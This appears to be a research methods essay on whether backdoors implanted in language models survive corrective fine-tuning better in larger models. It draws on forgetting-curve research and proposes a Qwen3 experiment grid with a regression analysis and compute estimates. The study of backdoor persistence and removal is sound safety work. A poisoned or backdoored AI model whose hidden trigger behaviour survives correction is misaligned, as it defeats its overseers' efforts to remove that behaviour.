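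However, a model that has learned nothing about these authors also hasn't learned how the answers are phrased, and similar phrasing raises the score. For comparison, Di Gennaro and colleagues include a 7B Llama 2 model trained only on the other 90% of the material. It scored about 0.40 on questions about authors it had never read about. If small Qwen models trained this way also scored close to 0.40, their apparent surplus would come from style, and no size would have retained anything. A control therefore has to receive all the training except the insertion, including the normal answers that teach the style of the data. In a sleeper agent experiment, this means training the control on the same ordinary questions and answers, without the examples that contain the trigger.

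### The same dispute about human memory

Psychologists have argued about this scoring problem for decades, because people who study a list more often also start from a higher level. In experiments that Elliott and colleagues describe, Slamecka and McElree had people study lists of words, word pairs or sentences either once or three times, then tested them immediately, after one day and after five days. Extra study raised the scores but had little effect on how many items people lost between tests. In 1983, they concluded that better-learned material is forgotten at the same rate as less well-learned material.

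In *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, Loftus (1985) objected that the conclusion depends on counting items lost. He compared two lumps of radioactive material that weigh 20 and 10 units and decay by the same law. After a day, the larger lump has lost 12.6 units and the smaller one 6.3. Measured by units lost, the larger lump decays twice as fast, although its atoms have the same chance of decaying as those in the smaller lump.

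The ratio would give the right answer for the lumps, but only because weight is proportional to the amount of material. A score on a memory test may not be proportional to what a person has stored. Loftus therefore proposed comparing times. The experimenter picks two levels that both groups pass through and measures how long each group takes to fall from the upper one to the lower one. After 0.69 days, the 20-unit lump is down to 10 units, and from then on it follows the same course as the smaller lump did. If forgetting doesn't depend on the starting level, the two curves are the same except for a delay:

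score from the lower start at time t = score from the higher start at time t + delay

Loftus applied this to a 1929 experiment by Krueger on overtraining. People kept studying a list after they had mastered it, for a total of either 150% or 200% of the trials they had needed to master it. The 150% group took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 remembered items to 2.05, and the 200% group took 4.1 days, so the better-learned list faded more slowly. Four other sets of results showed the same pattern, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments.

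The method is easy to apply to language models. Suppose removal lowers the log-odds of a behaviour by 1 every 100 steps, whatever the model's size, and the small model starts at +3 and the large one at +6. After 400 steps, the trigger rate is 27% in the small model and 88% in the large one. Measured from the start of removal, the small model takes 500 steps to fall to 12% and the large one takes 800, so the large model still looks more persistent. But if timing starts when each model falls to 88%, both take 400 steps to reach 12%. The large model took 300 more steps in the first comparison because it first had to fall from +6 to +3, where the small model started.

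Log-odds lost would also have given the right answer here, because the example assumes a constant fall in log-odds. Timing the fall between two levels works without that assumption. The times are the same for trigger rates and log-odds, because converting one into the other doesn't change when a model passes a given level. The method does assume that a given trigger rate means the same thing at every model size, which is less certain for two different networks than for two groups of people.

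The method also works only if the curves overlap. The poisoned 0.6B agents averaged about 14% after supervised fine-tuning, and the 4B agents never fell far below 90%, so the two averages did not pass through any of the same levels. To use the method, someone would have to continue clean training until the backdoor in the 4B agents weakened, or give the 0.6B agents a much stronger backdoor.

Slamecka replied that the comparison mixes memories of different ages. The better-learned material takes longer to fall to the shared level, so more time has passed since people studied it. Under Jost's law, an old rule in psychology, the older of two equally strong memories fades more slowly, so the slower forgetting that Loftus found could be an effect of the memories' age.

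The question is still open. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, agree with Slamecka and McElree but cite recent results on both sides. The answer still depends partly on the choice of score. In *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information* (2023), absolute losses showed a difference in forgetting in one experiment and none in the other, while relative losses showed a difference overall.

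Language models have a version of the age problem too. In the invented example, the large model has been through 300 more steps of removal than the small one when it passes 88%. It may have nearly finished learning the removal data by then, which would leave smaller errors to correct and put less pressure on the backdoor. Under a decaying schedule, its learning rate would also be lower. Keeping the learning rate constant during removal eliminates only the schedule's effect. To estimate the remaining effect, the experimenter can time the same fall in two copies of a single model, one saved early in insertion and one saved late. If the late copy falls more slowly, starting higher slows the fall even at a fixed size, and a difference between sizes would have to exceed that slowdown to count as a size effect.

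## A design that separates model size from training dose

Whichever score the experimenter uses, a larger model can finish with a higher S1 because removal erases less from it, which is a direct effect of size, or because it started with a higher S0. Insertion length complicates the comparison, since longer insertion raises S0 and may also add persistence that the measured S0 misses. This gives four causal paths:

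- size → S1
- size → S0 → S1
- insertion length → S0 → S1
- insertion length → S1

There is some evidence for something like the last path, the least obvious one. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports a test in which OLMo-2, an open 7B model, was trained on 52 million tokens of chemistry text after its instruction training. The model then forgot some of the instruction examples. Among examples with the same loss before the chemistry training, it forgot those that already had low loss after pretraining about a quarter as much as the others.

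If large models learn faster, a single comparison can't match both insertion length and S0 across sizes. The experimenter has to vary insertion length within each size and separate the paths afterwards.

### Total effect and effect at fixed strength

Epidemiologists would call S0 a mediator, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The total effect of size includes every path from size to S1, while the controlled direct effect is what remains when all the models have the same S0. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* illustrates the difference by explaining that if country of birth affects a disease partly through some risk factor, a regression that includes the risk factor estimates only the part of the effect that bypasses it.

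Training models of every size on the same insertion data lets us estimate the total effect of size. Hu and colleagues did this, so the rise in their final trigger rates from 13.1% to 92.7% is a total effect. Stopping insertion when each model reaches the same S0 removes the part of that effect that acts through S0, but insertion length still differs between sizes.

A simple model shows how far apart the two answers can be. Let T be the number of insertion tokens, N the number of parameters in billions, and S0 and S1 the strengths in log-odds:

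S0 = α + β log₁₀ N + γ log₂ T

S1 = a + b log₁₀ N + c S0 + d log₂ T

Here b is the direct effect of making the model ten times larger. The two usual designs estimate something else:

equal insertion data: b + cβ

equal S0: b − dβ/γ

The second expression follows because a model ten times larger needs β/γ fewer doublings of training to reach the same S0, and each doubling contributes d.

As an invented example, suppose that size has no direct effect (b = 0), and that β = 2, γ = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 0.5. For every tenfold increase in size, S1 then rises by 1.6 if insertion data is equal and falls by 1.0 if S0 is equal. A laboratory that matched insertion data would report that larger models retain the behaviour better, and one that matched S0 would report the reverse, even though removal affects all sizes equally.

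A real effect of model size could also go in either direction, so the experimenter should test for both. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), text planted in public discussions made models favour a particular answer. Before instruction training, the shift was about the same at every size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

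### The grid

The following experiment is large enough to separate the paths and still fairly cheap.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B |
| Insertion | Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00003, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 million tokens |
| Seeds | Three for each size and length |
| Removal | Full fine-tuning on pirate answers for 10 million tokens, at 0.00003 or 0.00005 |

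O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 over newer Qwen releases because it has dense models, which use all their weights for every token, across this whole range. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which would make N ambiguous. One such model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, reached about the same loss as a dense model with 8.5 billion.

Each insertion length needs its own run, with its own warm-up and a learning rate that decays fully by the end. The checkpoints in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* were instead taken mid-schedule. At 8,192 tokens a step, the four lengths range from 122 to about 7,800 steps. All the examples should be new, since repeated passes could be a different kind of dose. For a given seed, using the same examples in the same order at every size makes the comparison between sizes more precise.

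This design uses the same two removal rates as the Qwen-2.5 sweep but keeps the insertion rate at 0.00003. If a size trend again disappears at the higher removal rate, a change in the insertion rate can't be the reason.

Removal should use a constant learning rate after warm-up, with tests at 1, 3 and 10 million tokens. Each run then covers three removal budgets, and continuing every run to the end would catch at least some behaviours that come back.

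The grid has 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 insertion runs and twice as many removal runs, 144. The six models have 60.3 billion parameters in total, and each goes through removal 24 times, so removal costs

6 × 60.3 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ × 24 ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

Insertion takes 85 million tokens per seed at each size, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in all. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, a good rate for one H100 GPU, the two stages together take about 125 GPU-hours. Testing, failed runs, a pilot study and a control without the implanted behaviour at each size would add to this. Memory is the harder constraint, because full fine-tuning with Adam commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or over 500 gigabytes for the 32B model.

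Testing one behaviour may not be enough to support a general conclusion. *CapTrack* found no general trend with model size, but smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. If there is spare compute, repeating the grid for a second behaviour would probably be more useful than adding seeds.

### The regression

The analysis adds the removal rate to the equation for S1. Let H be 0 for runs at the lower rate and 1 for runs at the higher:

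S1 = a + b log₁₀ N + c S0 + d log₂ T + e H + f (H × log₁₀ N)

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Change in S1 for a model ten times larger with the same S0 and insertion length, at the lower removal rate |
| c | How much of each extra unit of S0 is left after removal (1 if all of it, 0 if none) |
| d | Change in S1 from doubling insertion length when S0 stays the same |
| e | Change in S1 from using the higher removal rate on a 1B model |
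| f | How much the size effect changes at the higher removal rate |

Using the change in strength, S1 − S0, as the outcome lowers c by 1 and leaves b, d, e and f unchanged. On the log-odds scale, the experimenter therefore doesn't have to choose between final strength and strength lost.

The equation has to include insertion length. According to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a controlled direct effect has a causal meaning only after adjustment for anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Insertion length may affect both S0 and S1, and leaving it out of the invented example would give a size effect of −1.0 when the true value is 0. The estimate also requires that nothing else that affects persistence changes with size. Developers may train small chat models on the outputs of large ones, so the experimenter should check how each model was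 made.

With insertion length included, the regression couldn't separate b, c and d if size and length determined S0 exactly, as they do in the simple model. The grid would give only two slopes for three unknowns: b + cβ for size at a fixed length, and cγ + d for length at a fixed size. Random differences in S0 between seeds help, but in fine-tuning they may be small.

The experimenter therefore needs to change S0 without changing size or length, for example by replacing some of the triggered examples with ordinary ones. Testing half and a quarter of the usual number of triggered examples at the 16-million-token length, with one seed, adds 12 insertion runs and 24 removal runs, and increases compute by about 15%. This solution is imperfect because the mix of examples may affect persistence directly.

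The sizes also need to overlap in S0. In the invented example, the 32B model starts about 3.5 units above the 0.6B model at any given insertion length. The four lengths move each model through 6 units, so the smallest and largest share a range of about 2.5. If the lengths had been 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, each model would have covered only 3 units and these two would not have overlapped. The regression would still produce a value for b, but only by extending the straight lines beyond the data. A plot of S0 for every run, by size, shows how much the sizes overlap. If the overlap is poor, the small models need longer runs and the large ones shorter runs.

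Even with good overlap, the size effect may depend on S0. For example, large models might keep a firmly learned behaviour better than small models do but lose a weak one just as fast. Adding the product of log₁₀ N and S0 to the regression lets the experimenter estimate this dependence and report the size effect at several starting strengths within the shared range.

Random error in measuring S0 also makes the regression adjust too little for starting strength, so some of the difference in starting strength appears in b as a size effect. A single measure may also miss part of a behaviour's strength. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models had a bigger advantage at reproducing learned answers in their original form than at answering paraphrased questions. A second measure of S0, such as strength under a paraphrased trigger, is therefore as useful here as it is for matching.

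Finally, the number of runs overstates how much evidence the experiment provides about size. Two removal runs from one insertion run are not independent, and there are only six pretrained models, any of which might be unusual. If quirks of individual models shift S1 with a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds, the 90% interval for b with six sizes is at least ±0.76, however many seeds the experimenter runs. Narrowing it further requires more models, which in practice means a second family. An easy check is to leave out each size in turn and see whether the trend remains.

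### Fixing the controls in advance

Two 2026 studies of other subjects show how to test whether a size trend comes from the training settings.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four Gemma 4 models as sellers with reinforcement learning. They first used the same learning rate for every size, then added runs at three times that rate. The score ran from −0.3 to 1, and the table shows the gain over the untrained model.

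| Size | Gain at the shared rate | Gain at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the shared rate, the gain rises steadily with size. At the higher rate, the 4.5B model gains the most and the three larger models are close together. The training logs suggest why. At the shared rate, the smallest model had moved least from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.0088 against 0.0485 for the largest. Tripling the rate brought it to 0.047. A persistence experiment should record the same quantity during removal, because a backdoor that survives in a model that hardly changed says little about size. (The higher-rate runs were also shorter, so the two columns differ in more than the rate.)

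Before running any model, Tabacof and Joglekar fixed the evaluation protocol and named four main comparisons, one for the gain at each model size under the shared rate. They labelled all other results exploratory, including all the higher-rate results, and logged each departure from the plan. The log includes a bug in the test program that hid the seller's messages from the buyer and changed some scores by up to 0.4, far more than any difference in the table.

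The study also has weaknesses that the grid avoids. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, so they couldn't report a p-value for the size trend. About half the rise at the shared rate occurs between 4.5B and 12B, where the architecture also changes. They restarted the learning-rate schedule to lengthen the shared-rate runs, and couldn't tell how much of the 31B model's later improvement came from the restart.

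*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) studies grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Ootani trained models with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on small artificial tasks. In one, a symbol could stand for different digits depending on its position. At a moderate level of this conflict, 7 of 12 runs succeeded with the smallest model, 2 with the middle one and none with the largest.

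Ootani had chosen the learning rate and training budget for the smallest model, so those settings could have caused the largest model's deficit. To check this, Ootani planned control runs for the largest model and fixed the rules for judging them before starting. At two lower learning rates, 1 of 12 and 0 of 12 runs succeeded, and with three times the training budget, 1 of 12 did. At both lower rates, the model learned an easy version of the task, without the conflict, in all four attempts, so the settings weren't preventing it from learning. The deficit seems to be real within the range tested, though the controls covered only one kind of task.

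In a backdoor experiment, the equivalent of the easy task is learning to talk like a pirate. The experimenter should check that every model has learned this at each removal rate. If the 32B model keeps both its backdoor and its normal style, the removal training has failed to teach it the new style, and the run isn't evidence that the backdoor is persistent.

Ootani also had to drop an earlier finding that the smallest model did best at a medium level of weight decay. In the new experiment, this pattern did not appear at any size, including the smallest. Without rerunning the smallest model under the new settings, Ootani could have mistaken a change in procedure for an effect of size.

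### What the possible results would mean

Before training, the experimenter has to decide how large an effect of model size would matter. A reasonable margin is a change of 1 in the log-odds for a tenfold increase in N, which would take a trigger rate from 50% to 73%. Without a margin, a wide interval that includes zero is easy to misread as evidence that size makes no difference.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how a margin works. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a classifier of unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each and a margin of 2 percentage points set in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The interval excludes zero, so there was a difference, but it includes the 2-point margin, so the test couldn't establish whether the difference was large enough to matter. The learning rates, also set in advance,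 may explain much of the gap. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its planned rate than at its best one, compared with 0.2 points for full fine-tuning.

The grid's main result is the 90% interval for the size effect at each removal rate. The size effect is b at the lower rate and b + f at the higher rate.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both intervals lie above +1, and the effect stays positive whichever size is left out | Removal erases less from larger models |
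| S1 rises with size at equal insertion lengths, but both intervals lie between −1 and +1 | Dose artefact: larger models learn the behaviour more firmly, and removal treats the sizes about equally |
| S1 does not rise with size at equal insertion lengths, and both intervals lie between −1 and +1 | Any size effect is too small to matter |
| The interval for f excludes zero | The size effect depends on how harsh removal is |
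| An interval includes zero but extends beyond −1 or +1 | No detectable effect, though a large one remains possible |
| An interval excludes zero but crosses −1 or +1 | There is an effect, but it may be too small to matter |
| Both intervals lie below −1 | Removal erases more from larger models |

If implanted behaviours last longer in larger models only because the training dose differed, the total effect is still real, and that is what matters for poisoned data. But this result would not show that removal works less well on larger models.

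### A version for a small budget

An experimenter with less compute can keep the four sizes from 0.6B to 8B, two insertion lengths (4 and 64 million tokens), both removal rates and two seeds. These 16 insertion runs and 32 removal runs would take roughly 13 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute for the full grid. Giving one of the two seeds half as many triggered examples would vary S0 without extra runs, but random differences between seeds would then blur the comparison. With only four models, the interval for b will be wide, so this version could reveal a large dose artefact but probably couldn't show that a size effect is small.

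Using LoRA for removal at every size saves less than a third of the compute. The rough estimate of 4N FLOPs per token leaves out the LoRA's own parameters, which *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) counts at 6 FLOPs each. The rank-64 LoRAs that O'Neill and colleagues trained had 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters as the model, which raises the estimate to between 4.2N and 4.8N. LoRA may also need more steps. It mainly saves memory, which could make it possible to include the 14B model.

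The smallest useful experiment uses only one model size. Running all four insertion lengths on the 4B model, with three seeds and both removal rates, takes about 8 GPU-hours. This measures how much S1 changes with insertion length alone, though it can't detect a size effect. If going from 4 to 16 million tokens changes S1 as much as going from a small model to a large one did in an earlier study, and that study's doses differed by a similar factor, dose alone could explain its size trend.
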